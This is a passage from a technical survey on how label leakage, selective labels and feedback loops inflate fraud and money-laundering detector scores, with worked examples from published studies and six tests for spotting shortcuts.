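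A card's history is therefore legitimate evidence, as an author's earlier reviews are on Yelp, but only if it is limited to payments made before the one being judged. The winning team's average for a client also includes later payments, which a bank wouldn't have when deciding whether to approve the payment. NVIDIA's sample code for the summary features also averages over every payment in the table. These methods suit a competition, where the whole test file is available at once, but the AUC overstates how well the detector could perform in a live system.

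Reuse also doesn't imply that every payment on a stolen card is fraudulent, since the owner may have bought groceries with it the same morning. A detector that gives all of a client's payments the same score can't separate the thief's payments from the owner's. The same-user links in YelpChi pose a similar problem.

*Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) shows how to use such links without using future information. For each new session on a platform, its detector finds earlier sessions that share an identifier, such as the account, device or network. It keeps only those whose labels have already arrived and calculates four inputs from them: the number of labelled sessions, the number that were fraudulent, the fraudulent share, and whether there were any labelled sessions.

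Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive and a device returns on day 100. It had a fraudulent session on day 50, a genuine one on day 60 and another fraudulent one on day 90. The detector counts two labelled sessions and one fraud, because the label for day 90 hasn't arrived yet. This delay is realistic for card payments, where chargeback requests usually come nearly a month after the payment, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020).

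This solves the timing problem but not the labelling problem. If the people who confirm fraud also treat shared devices as evidence of it, a count of past frauds on the device will predict their verdicts even where those verdicts are wrong.

### Labels spread by device and card

At least one research dataset has labels of this kind. *Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection* (2022) uses ten weeks of card payments from 2019, which a large cross-border e-commerce company collected in four countries. The detector uses a user's activity over the previous month to predict whether someone is paying with a stolen card. Some of the fraud labels come from banks' chargeback reports. The rest come from label propagation, in which the company uses device and card information to mark similar payments as fraud too.

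Propagation has the sensible purpose of catching frauds that cardholders overlook. How many legitimate payments it mislabels depends on who else uses the device. For example, a thief might make four payments from a computer in an internet café, other customers might make six, and a cardholder might dispute one of the thief's. The table compares labeling only the disputed payment as fraud with labeling every payment from that computer as fraud.

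| | Chargeback only | Spread by device |
|---|---|---|
| Payments labelled fraud | 1 | 10 |
| Frauds that get the right label | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Genuine payments that get the wrong label | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A detector that flags everything from this computer has perfect precision against the spread labels and 40% precision against the truth. In the earlier formula, propagation raises the hit rate r(x) for payments from linked devices, which is what the company wants, but it also raises the false positive rate q(x) for the same payments. Shared devices are therefore associated with fraud labels partly because they are a real sign of fraud and partly because of how the labels were assigned.

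The 2022 detector can learn the propagation rule directly if its inputs identify devices or cards. Otherwise, it can still learn the rule in part, because payments from one device often resemble each other in other ways.

Strong results from shared devices are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* also describes 151,112 online purchases, one per user, in which devices and internet addresses linked to fraud had unusually many users. Fraudsters who open many accounts from one machine would produce this pattern, but so would a company that marks every account on a machine as fraudulent after catching one. To tell the two apart, a company could record which labels came from chargebacks and which it spread from other accounts, then test its detector separately on the chargeback group. That test would leave out any fraud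 that no cardholder reported.

### Balance columns in simulated payments

Labels in simulated data are correct by construction, because the program that generates the payments also determines which ones are fraudulent. PaySim, a simulation of mobile-money transfers, has 6.3 million transactions, of which 0.13% are fraud. According to *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), its inputs include the transaction type, the amount and the updates to account balances. The balances could still leak the labels to a detector.

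If someone with 500 in an account sends 200, the balance afterwards should be 300. When it is, the later balance gives a detector no new information, because the detector can calculate it from the earlier balance and the amount. If the balance is still 500, something stopped the payment after the customer sent it. If a simulator cancelled the payments it had marked as fraud and let the others through, only the fraudulent payments would leave the balance unchanged, and a detector could identify them by subtraction.

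A developer can check for this by comparing how often the arithmetic fails among fraudulent and genuine payments. Even a few frauds revealed by their balances could distort a small test. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* tests on 8,000 PaySim transactions at the original fraud rate, which would include about ten frauds, so each one revealed this way would add about ten percentage points to recall. Dropping the later balances would not hurt a live detector, since it has to classify a payment before they exist.

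## Blocked payments and investigated alerts as training labels

A simulated payment has a true label even if the simulator cancels it, but a real payment that a bank blocks may never get one. Banks fill in these missing labels in different ways, and some record a payment as confirmed fraud because the old system flagged it.

### The path of one payment

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system for screening card payments, modelled on one that their industrial partner runs. Simple rules first deny payments that look clearly fraudulent. The system authorises the rest, and then more rules and a trained model score them. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record what they find. The other authorised payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them. If enough time passes without a dispute, the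 system counts them as genuine.

Other companies let the model itself block payments. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at the travel site Booking.com, point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that the company then only suspects that the blocked payment was fraudulent, so it shouldn't count the payment as labelled.

| What happens to the payment | What the company learns | Label in the training data |
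|---|---|---|
| A rule or model blocks it | Nothing more | None, or the old system's opinion |
| It goes through and an investigator phones the cardholder | The cardholder's answer, soon afterwards | Close to the true label |
| It goes through and the cardholder disputes it | The cardholder's claim, often weeks later | Usually the true label |
| It goes through and nobody complains | Nothing more | "Genuine" by default, which is wrong if the cardholder overlooked a fraud |

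The company's labels are therefore selective. Let X be a payment's inputs, Y be 1 if the payment is fraudulent, and D be 1 if the company let it through. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among payments with those inputs that went through. The company wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among all payments with those inputs.

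Suppose 300 of 1,000 late-night gift-card purchases are fraudulent, and the old filter blocks 290 of them along with 110 genuine purchases, using information that the new model won't have. Only 10 of the 600 purchases left for training are fraudulent, so the new model learns a risk of 1.7% instead of 30%. If the company then switches off the old filter, the new model will approve most of the fraud.

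Leaving blocked payments out of the training data can therefore make dangerous payments look safe. Labelling all blocked payments as fraud avoids that mistake but creates another, which can grow each time the company replaces its model.

### Models trained on their predecessors' flags

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, say it is common practice to treat one model's flags as confirmed fraud when training the next. They tested the consequences on more than 500,000 account-opening applications at a large retail bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent.

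They trained the first model on three months of applications with the bank's labels, tuned it on the fourth month and tested it on the fifth. Then they moved everything forward by a month and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, they labelled an application as fraud in the training and validation data if an earlier model had flagged it. They also labelled the frauds that earlier models had missed, since a bank that opens a fraudster's account eventually finds out. The only wrong labels were therefore those of honest applicants whom an earlier model had flagged.

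In each round the researchers chose a cutoff at which the model flagged 5% of the validation applications labelled genuine. Banks usually require such a limit because flagging honest applicants drives customers away. Someone running this system would have believed the false positive rate stayed at 5%, but the rate measured against the bank's own labels roughly tripled between the first and last rounds. It rose from 8% to 30% for older applicants. The paper gives 15% for younger applicants in both rounds, which is probably a misprint, since a rise from about 5% to 15% would fit the reported tripling and no change contradicts it.

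Out of 10,000 applications, about 100 are fraudulent. A model with a 5% false positive rate flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The next training set labels all 495 as fraud along with the 100 real frauds, so 83% of its fraud labels are wrong. Catching more fraud wouldn't improve this percentage, because the frauds the model misses are labeled correctly later anyway.

In terms of the earlier formula, the hit rate r(x) is 1 for every kind of application. The false positive rate q(x) is 1 for the kinds that the old model flags and 0 for the others. The chance of a fraud label, f(x), is then 1 for every kind the old model flags, however low the real risk. A new model that fits these labels well will flag all of those applications too.

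The cutoff makes matters worse because the 5% limit applies only to applications still labelled genuine, which no longer include the honest people whom the previous model flagged. Suppose each model flags everyone its predecessor would have flagged, plus 5% of the other honest applicants. The real false positive rate is then 5% in the first round and 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.75% in the second. It reaches 14.3% in the third and 18.5% in the fourth, which lies between the final rates Pombal and colleagues give for the two age groups. The rate in round k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, so it would keep rising towards 100%.

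The researchers first tried setting a separate cutoff for each age group so that both groups had the same false positive rate on the validation data, but the groups' real rates still tended to drift apart as wrong labels accumulated. They then tried dropping the oldest training data, which seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and the real false positive rate but widened the gap between the age groups.

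This experiment represents a bad case, in which nobody reviews the flagged applications and no rejected applicant successfully complains. How fast errors build up at an actual bank would depend on how many flags its staff check. The bank that collected the data presumably also screened applications at the time, so some of the labels the researchers treated as real may be wrong.

### Learning from mistakes that only go one way

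A company can refuse to treat blocks as confirmed fraud, but it then has little evidence that any block was wrong. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem in a detector tested on payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, another language model studies past mistakes and proposes rules that block some level-3 payments or release some level-4 ones. A program accepts a rule only if past outcomes support it.

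Missed frauds are easy to find because the payments went through and somebody later reported them, but wrongly blocked payments leave no such record. Tan and colleagues therefore use level-3 payments, which went through, as a stand-in for level-4 payments. If nearly all level-3 payments of some kind turned out to be genuine, they infer that level-4 payments of that kind are fairly safe to release. This works only if the two levels are similar enough.

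Tan and colleagues tested the system on 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the weekly rules raised recall by 7.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4, while the share of payments blocked hardly changed. The share of fraudulent money that the system stopped rose by 19.3 points. Tan and colleagues think this gain may be larger because the system can learn directly from missed frauds but has to rely on a cautious estimate when it releases payments.

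Each new blocking rule also removes evidence about itself, because the payments that match it no longer go through. The system re-examines its rules every week but retires one only if the evidence against it is fairly strong. A bad rule that passed its first check could therefore survive because nobody sees which payments it wrongly blocks.

### Money-laundering alerts at a Norwegian bank

Money laundering, or hiding the criminal origin of money, leaves even less evidence than card fraud. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes the usual process, in which a bank's system raises an alert and an employee either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities. More than 98% of alerts can be false. Banks hear little about what happens to their reports, and laundering has no direct victim who would dispute the transaction. A case that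 the system's rules miss may stay hidden for a long time.

*AMLgentex* (2025) notes that the transactions a bank reports aren't always confirmed as crimes either, and that criminals may have changed their methods by the time confirmation arrives.

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, studied how to train on such records at DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB's rules raise alerts, staff dismiss most of them after a simple check, and experienced inspectors investigate the rest before deciding what to report. The researchers had three kinds of training data from April 2014 to June 2016:

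- 13,782 normal transactions, picked at random from those that raised no alert and that nobody investigated.
- 13,782 unreported alerts, including 1,036 that became part of a full investigation.
- 603 transactions that the bank reported.

Their model estimated the chance that the bank would report a transaction. Its roughly 1,100 inputs described the sender, the receiver and their transactions over the previous two months, along with the results of earlier alerts about them. Those results let the model repeat the bank's past suspicions about a customer, although they aren't leaks in the narrow sense, because they were available when the model made its estimate.

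The researchers trained versions of the model on datasets of the same size, leaving out one kind of unreported transaction at a time. They tested these versions on 147 reported transactions, 2,410 unreported alerts and 2,410 normal transactions from the second half of 2016.

| Training data | AUC, all test transactions | AUC, alerts only | AUC, reported against normal | Share to check to find 95% of reports |
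|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.992 | 31.5% |
| Without unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 0.998 | 37.3% |
| Without normal transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 0.925 | 45.2% |

The figures for reported against normal transactions can be calculated from the two columns before them. The test set has as many normal transactions as unreported alerts, so the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group.

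Jullum and colleagues conclude that a bank should train on all three kinds of transaction. Many earlier studies had compared reported transactions only with normal ones. The table shows that a model trained that way separates these two groups almost perfectly but is much worse at telling a reported alert from a dismissed one. It also greatly overestimates the chance that dismissed alerts would be reported. A model would behave this way if it had mostly learned to recognise transactions that set off the bank's rules.

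Leaving normal transactions out of the training data barely hurt performance when the test contained only alerts. Including them raised the AUC against normal transactions from 0.925 to 0.992. Some of that gain may come from learning the alert rules, because every reported transaction had set off an alert and no normal one had. A model that recognised alerts perfectly but couldn't tell reported alerts from unreported ones would have an AUC of 1 against normal transactions, 0.5 against unreported alerts, and 0.75 overall. The test can't separate the ability to recognise alerts from the ability to recognise money laundering.

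If the model's job is to predict which transactions a bank's inspectors would report, their past decisions are the right labels for the transactions they examined. Norwegian law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and a bank meets this duty whether or not a court later finds a crime.

The defence is weaker for transactions that nobody examined. Jullum and colleagues cite an old estimate that laundering made up 0.05% to 0.1% of transfers on an international bank network. At that rate, the 13,782 normal training transactions would include about 7 to 14 cases of laundering. So few wrong labels would hardly affect the model's average performance. But the model would have no correctly labelled example of laundering that escapes the rules, and it would score lower on the test if it ranked such a transaction above a reported one.

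The model could still save the bank a lot of work, though only in finding the suspicious transactions it already finds. DNB's staff had examined 51.5% of the transactions in the test set. When the transactions were ranked by the model's scores, the top 31.5% contained 95% of the reported ones, and the top 20.3% contained 80%. The researchers scaled down the bank's workload to allow for the missed reports and estimated savings of 36% and 51%, respectively.

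*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, seems to support the opposite treatment of investigated cases. Models trained only on claims the insurer had labelled as laundering did worst. Models trained with every investigated claim as a positive example ranked the laundering claims much better, and also did better than models that treated the different outcomes as separate classes. At DNB, by contrast, the best models were trained with dismissed alerts as negative examples.

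The paper's explanation for the improvement is that the insurer's model had more suspicious cases to learn from. The model may also have learned to recognise claims likely to be investigated. Only investigated claims can be labelled as laundering, so a model that did this would rank the labelled claims highly. This would help most in a test where few of the other claims had been investigated. At DNB, half of the unreported test transactions were dismissed alerts, so recognising alerts helped less. The insurer's labels are also weak evidence of crime. They record internal conclusions after limited investigations, and according to public court records, none of the reported cases has led to a prosecution for money laundering.

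### Models that only rank alerts

A bank can avoid using a model on transactions that nobody has investigated. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that keeps the bank's rules and adds a model that scores only the alerts. The model either puts the most suspicious alerts first or removes the least suspicious ones. Training only on alerts makes sense here because the model never scores anything else. DNB's results support this, since leaving normal transactions out of training made almost no difference to the ranking of alerts.

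The researchers used about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 bank accounts. Investigators had found fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts suspicious. The model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones.

Part of that success came from inputs describing how many other accounts an account dealt with, which raised recall by 11.6 percentage points. The researchers also tried inputs measuring an account's distance from known suspicious accounts, which added 13.4 points when labels were available immediately but at most 6.4 when they arrived a week late. A test that ignores the time investigations take would therefore exaggerate how much past labels help.

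Ranking alerts can't uncover laundering that the rules miss, and it may also create selective labels of its own. Once the model removes an alert, no investigator looks at it, so the bank won't learn if the model was wrong. If the bank then labels all removed alerts harmless and trains the next model on them, it repeats the mistake that Pombal and colleagues studied, this time with false "genuine" labels. Ranking the alerts without removing any avoids this if investigators eventually review the whole list.

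Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how well a model trained on alerts ranks all payments. They used 54.8 million online card payments from 2014 and 2015, 0.24% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Alert precision is the share of a day's alerts that are fraudulent.

| Labels used for training | Alert precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' findings about recent alerts | 0.73 | 0.87 |
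| All payments, with labels that arrive a week late | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Both of the above, by averaging the two models' scores | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| All recent payments, with labels available at once | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The model trained on alerts had the lowest AUC because it ranked ordinary payments badly. But on the top-ranked payments that investigators check, it outperformed even the model trained with every recent label, which no real system could have. Most of its training examples looked suspicious, so it learned to separate fraud from payments that only resemble it. Averaging its scores with those of a model trained on all payments gave the most precise alerts.

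All the models in this comparison learned only from payments that had passed the blocking rules, so their scores don't measure whether those rules blocked the right payments.

### Alerts that nobody investigated

Training on alerts works in these studies because people had investigated the alerts. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) show in *Argo-Bench* that it can fail badly when the labels are another system's decisions. They simulated a food-delivery company in New York to test AI agents on office data. Because they programmed the fraud themselves, they know which couriers steal.

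In one task, an agent had to review 308 couriers whom the company's automated risk engine had warned in the second half of the year but never deactivated. The instructions suggested learning from how the engine had treated couriers it warned in the first half. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this. It labeled couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, and labeled the rest as honest. It then trained several models, which reached an AUC of 0.932 against these labels on later cases.

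Astra deactivated one courier, who wasn't among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find, and caught none of the 78.

The engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it did not deactivate were thieves too. Deactivation was therefore strong evidence of theft, but a warned courier who was not deactivated was still more likely than not to be a thief. A perfect copy of the engine would have made the same decisions and cleared all 456.

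With a shorter prompt that didn't mention the engine's history, Astra compared delivery records with the buildings where the orders were meant to go. It caught 40 of the 78 thieves and banned no innocent courier. The shorter prompt also left out a description of the theft scheme and its costs, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Still, the company's data contained the evidence needed to catch many of the thieves, and an AUC of 0.932 did not reveal that the models had missed it.

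### Why reweighting doesn't bring back missing cases

Inverse probability weighting is a standard statistical correction for samples that contain too few cases of some kind. If a bank lets through one in four payments of a certain kind, each one that goes through counts four times in training. In general, a case with probability P(D = 1 | x) of getting a label receives the weight 1 / P(D = 1 | x).

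The correction needs two assumptions. First, among payments with the same inputs, the decision to let one through must be unrelated to whether it is fraudulent. Second, every kind of payment must have some chance of going through, which statisticians call positivity. If the bank blocks every payment of some kind, the weight is undefined (1/0) and there are no payments to apply it to. A model can then score that kind of payment only by extrapolating from other kinds.

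De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the positivity assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because decision-makers never let through the cases they find easiest to reject. Automated filters make the problem worse because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. When employees review cases, they may judge the same case differently, so some cases of most kinds get through.

Weighting also failed when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' findings. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in the 2014–2015 data and from 0.73 to 0.59 in a smaller dataset from 2013. The payments that looked most like fraud were the most likely to get a label, so the correction gave them the least weight. As a result, the examples most needed for precise alerts had less influence on the model.

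Extrapolation sometimes works. The researchers repeated the experiment with training payments picked at random from those above €500. This time weighting improved the model, even though payments below €500 had no chance of selection, which again violated positivity. Weighting probably helped because selection no longer depended on how fraudulent a payment looked.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels with experts' decisions. They first estimate how likely experts are to select each case. Where that chance is below a small limit, such as 5%, they assume the experts are right and use the experts' decision as the label. They tried this on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They used the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The county learns whether an investigated child was later placed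 outside the home, but has no such outcome for calls that staff screened out.

With the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff rarely screened out a call with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that many calls were clearly safe and staff correctly screened them out. A model trained only on investigated calls made poor predictions for these safe calls, which a test on investigated calls alone would not have revealed. Adding the extra labels fixed the problem.

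For a fraud filter, the same remedy would mean labelling every consistently blocked payment as fraud, which is nearly what Pombal and colleagues did to produce their rising false positive rates. When many experts independently reject the same kind of case, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but a rule blocks the same kind of payment every time, whether or not it is fraud.

Even a bank that blocks nothing faces a version of this problem, because labels take time to arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past records alone can't guarantee a low error rate today. Suppose a model approved 1,000 payments this morning and none of them has a label yet. The bank's records are consistent with all 1,000 being genuine and with all 1,000 being fraudulent. A method that uses only those records must give the same answer in both cases, so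 it can't guarantee any error rate below 100%.

The proof is simple, but it shows that the bank has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change. Deng has staff audit a random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise handle automatically, then adds an allowance for the age of the results. For example, if the audits put the error rate at no more than 1%, the results are four weeks old on average, and the bank assumes that risk rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, today's limit is 1.4%. If the risk actually rises by 0.3 points a week, the true limit is 2.2%, and the audit results alone won't reveal the difference.

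## Tests that reveal a shortcut

Six tests can help show whether a detector's high score comes from recognising fraud or from copying the filter. The quickest takes an hour with data the developer already has. The slowest can take weeks, because someone has to determine whether individual cases are fraudulent without relying on the filter.

### Very simple rules

A developer can start by training a much simpler model on the same labels, such as a decision tree that sorts cases with only a handful of yes/no questions about their inputs. If the tree scores almost as well as the full detector, the developer can read its questions to check whether they describe fraud or how someone collected and labelled the data.

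*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on eleven public datasets of Twitter accounts labelled "bot" or "human". Its decision trees asked at most four questions about each account and used only the types of input that the best published detectors used. On seven of the ten datasets with a published accuracy, the tree came within five percentage points of it.

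| Dataset | Levels of questions | Tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy | Likely source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | The human accounts had all tweeted the word "earthquake" |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | The makers automatically labelled verified accounts human |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when collection began |
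| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | The makers looked for suspicious timing of retweets, which the tree had no data on |

On cresci-2017, a single yes/no question classified accounts with 98% accuracy, compared with 76% for calling every account a bot. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted "earthquake" to ask for details. The word therefore identifies people from that project and would be useless for recognising humans elsewhere.

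The twibot-2020 result is the closest parallel to a fraud filter. Hired workers labelled most of the accounts, but a rule labelled the verified ones, and checking only whether an account is verified reproduces much of the labelling.

A good score for a simple rule doesn't prove that the dataset contains a shortcut, because the task may really be simple. If thieves always tested stolen cards with a one-euro payment, a rule that checked for that payment would be an excellent fraud detector. A poor score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The tree probably did badly on rtbust-2019 because it lacked the input behind the labels, and a small tree might also be unable to copy a filter with hundreds of rules.

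### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A simple rule that works because the task is simple should also work on other data. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They gave the forests each account's counts of followers, followed accounts, tweets and list memberships. Most forests trained on one dataset did no better than guessing on another.

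The researchers then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared. Guessing would score 50%. In seven of ten cases, balanced accuracy was 52% to 62%, compared with 71% to 83% on held-out accounts from the training datasets. In the other three, it was 77% to 84%, but those left-out datasets shared accounts or collection methods with some of the training data.

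Simple rules work within each dataset but fail on others, so they probably describe the datasets rather than bots in general.

A detector that has learned nothing false could still fail on a new dataset that contains different kinds of bot. To examine this possibility, Hays and colleagues trained a small decision tree to identify which of seven datasets a spam bot came from. Its balanced accuracy was 75%, against about 14% for guessing. For human accounts from six datasets, it was 43%, against 17%. Accounts of the same kind differed a lot between datasets, which suggests that the differences came from how researchers collected them.

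The datasets remain in use. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, trained detectors on cresci-2017, caverlee-2011 and TwiBot-20. TwiBot-22, a newer dataset of a million users, combines eight hand-crafted labels with the predictions of seven existing classifiers, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025). A detector trained on it can learn any biases those classifiers share.

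A fraud detector's failure to transfer is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because language and behaviour vary with the subject. A detector could fail this way even if every label were correct. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes an earlier study in which accuracy averaged 86% within one domain and fell to between 52% and 64% on a domain left out of training.

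A detector can also do well on new data without having learned to recognise fraud. One trained on Yelp reviews from Chicago may do well on Yelp reviews from New York because the same filter labelled both. The same can happen with data from two companies if both filters tend to flag new accounts. The test is most useful when the new labels come from a different kind of evidence and the cases are otherwise similar.

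### Removing suspect inputs, or using nothing else

A developer who suspects that a detector relies on a particular cue, such as account age, can retrain it once without that cue and once on that cue alone. If the score drops sharply without the cue, the detector depended on it. If the detector gets most of its full score from the cue alone, the full score is little evidence of any other ability.

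Neither result shows whether the dependence is a mistake. In the earlier example with 10,000 reviews, removing account age from the detector that had both kinds of information would lower its AUC against the filter from 0.87 to 0.63, but raise its AUC against fraud from 0.84 to 1.00. A developer who saw only the filter labels would put account age back, even though it makes the detector worse at finding fraud.

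*Fact or Factitious?* (Kennedy, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) compared how well different inputs predicted the labels of about 157,000 Yelp reviews, half of them filtered. Facts about the reviewer predicted the labels best, while parts of speech and the balance of positive and negative words did not help. A review was more likely to be filtered if the reviewer had written more than two in a day, and more likely to be recommended if the reviewer's average review was long. Detectors that used these facts along with the words of the review were 70% to 73% accurate. The paper describes the reviewer's behaviour as predictive of deception, but the behaviour predicted whether Yelp had filtered the review.

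A detector that relies heavily on behaviour hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut, because behaviour may also indicate deception. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) studied the market for paid app reviews and assembled what it calls a gold-standard set of fakes. There too, facts about the reviewer and the app were the most useful inputs, and a random forest reached an AUC of 0.98.

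Removing an input is even less informative if it shares an origin with the label. Uddin (2026), in *SCAFDS*, ranks American banks by fraud risk in a simulated network. Taking away the inputs that describe connections between banks cut average precision from 0.515 to 0.249, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper concludes that those inputs are critical. But the same figures produced both the connections and the labels:

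- Each bank has a rate of suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the authorities.
- The value on a connection is the average of the two banks' rates, plus a little noise.
- A bank counts as fraudulent if it is in the top 15% on a score that combines its own rate with two other figures.

The average value across a bank's connections equals half the bank's own rate plus half the average rate of its neighbours. The connections therefore contain information about one of the inputs used to compute the label.

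Uddin tried to rule out leakage by shuffling the values among pairs of banks. Average precision was then 0.248, the same as with no values at all. This test can't rule out leakage, because shuffling destroys both leaked information and real evidence.

An unchanged score after removing an input is also ambiguous, because another input may carry the same information. A developer who deletes account age but keeps the number of reviews has probably left most of the cue in place. Removing a whole group of related inputs at once is safer.

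### Splitting by author, card and time

A random split often puts reviews by the same author in both the training and test sets. To measure the effect, a developer can train the same detector twice, once with a random split and once with each author's reviews kept together in one set. If the score is much lower with the second split, the detector had gained from recognising authors. For payments, the same test keeps each card's or client's transactions together.

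If a detector scores higher because the same authors appear in the training and test data, that gain is legitimate in a live system only if it comes from reviews and labels that existed at the time of the prediction. Putting each author's reviews in only one of the two sets shows how the detector would do on authors it has never seen.

Fraudsters who work together can also connect the training and test sets. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026), a simulation of fraud on travel platforms, keeps each group of cooperating fraudsters entirely in one set or the other. A plain neural network, included as a baseline for detectors that use links between accounts, still had an AUC of 0.938, although each of the ten user features differed by less than 0.3 standard deviations between fraudulent and legitimate users. Ten independent, normally distributed features with differences that small would give an AUC of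 at most about 0.75. If the network had no other inputs, it must have found patterns that checking one feature at a time would miss.

Splitting also has to come before any step that mixes cases together. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, list 20 published entries on card-fraud detection and the flaws they see in each. In about half, the researchers had balanced the classes before splitting the data, or appear to have done so. A common method, SMOTE, creates an artificial fraud somewhere on the line between two similar real ones:

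new fraud = fraud A + δ × (fraud B − fraud A), with δ a random number between 0 and 1

Balancing the European card data this way adds about 577 artificial frauds for every real one. After a random split, nearly every fraud in the test set is artificial and lies close to frauds in the training set.

Hayat and Magnier made this mistake deliberately. A network with no hidden layer reached 94% recall and 97.6% precision, and one with 16 hidden neurons reached 99.9% recall. They attribute these results to leakage, but they don't report the same networks with a correct split, so the experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed. Much of the precision comes from using a test set that is half fraud. The 94% recall and 97.6% precision imply a false positive rate of about 2.3%, which would reduce precision to about 7% at the real fraud rate.

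Most of the reviewed studies also ignored the order of the payments. Developers can instead split the data by time, training a detector on earlier cases and testing it on later ones, as in a live system. This is most revealing when the filter changed between the two periods. The developer trains on labels from before the change, tests on labels from after it, and compares the drop in performance with the drop over an equally long period without a change. An unusually large drop suggests that the detector had learned patterns specific to the old filter. It could also mean that fraudsters changed their methods, perhaps in response to the new filter, or that the new filter is worse. The European card data can't support this test because it covers only two days.

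Testing a detector on reviews that the filter has classified twice avoids the problem of changing fraud. Amos and colleagues found 5,815 Yelp reviews whose classification changed between 2012 and 2020. A developer could train a detector on the 2012 labels for reviews by other authors and see how it ranks these 5,815. Because every label in this group is reversed, an AUC well above 0.5 against the 2012 labels means an AUC equally far below 0.5 against the 2020 labels. The detector would then have learned a pattern that Yelp later abandoned, though the test would not show whether Yelp was right to abandon it.

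### Matched pairs

A more direct test compares cases that differ only in the suspect cue. A developer can copy a review's record, change the account's age from three years to three weeks and run the detector again. If the score jumps, the detector uses account age.

Edited records can be impossible, such as a three-week-old account with ten years of reviews, and a detector's score for such a record means little. The jump in score also doesn't show that account age is a shortcut, since account age may be real evidence of fraud. To find out, a developer can test the detector on pairs of records that share the suspect cue but have different true labels. A detector that relies only on the cue can't tell the two records in a pair apart, so its AUC on these pairs is 0.5.

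Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind in *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* after finding a shortcut in their own data. They had simulated company records as networks of employees, suppliers, bank accounts, addresses and phone numbers, and planted frauds in them, such as a new employee whose salary goes to an account held by a colleague's emergency contact. The detectors had to link each new employee or supplier to the existing employee behind the fraud. One network detector had an average precision of 0.997, compared with 0.502 for a set of auditors' rules.

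The researchers distrusted such a good result, so they removed everything except the pattern of links and trained simple models on what remained. One model used only how many links of each type a person and their neighbours had. It still separated the frauds from innocent look-alikes with an AUC of 0.990.

The program that planted the frauds gave the guilty employee an extra emergency contact that innocent employees did not get. The look-alikes had a telltale pattern too. The two people listed each other as emergency contacts in 48 of the 156 look-alikes and in none of the 144 frauds.

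In a second version, the same program built an innocent twin for every fraud, with the same pattern of links. Each twin differs from its fraud only in the supporting records, such as a conflict-of-interest declaration or a phone call to verify new bank details. No single record settles the question, because each is suspicious in roughly 70% of frauds and 15% of twins. Models given only the links now did no better than chance at telling frauds from twins, with AUCs between 0.493 and 0.514.

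The average precision of three network detectors fell from 0.96–1.00 on the first version to 0.58–0.67 on the second. Some of that fall is due to the harder task, since the twins are difficult cases and the records are noisy. But the detectors also had trouble with the records. Their AUCs on the twins ranged from 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a set of rules that used the records and 0.85 for a model built from many decision trees.

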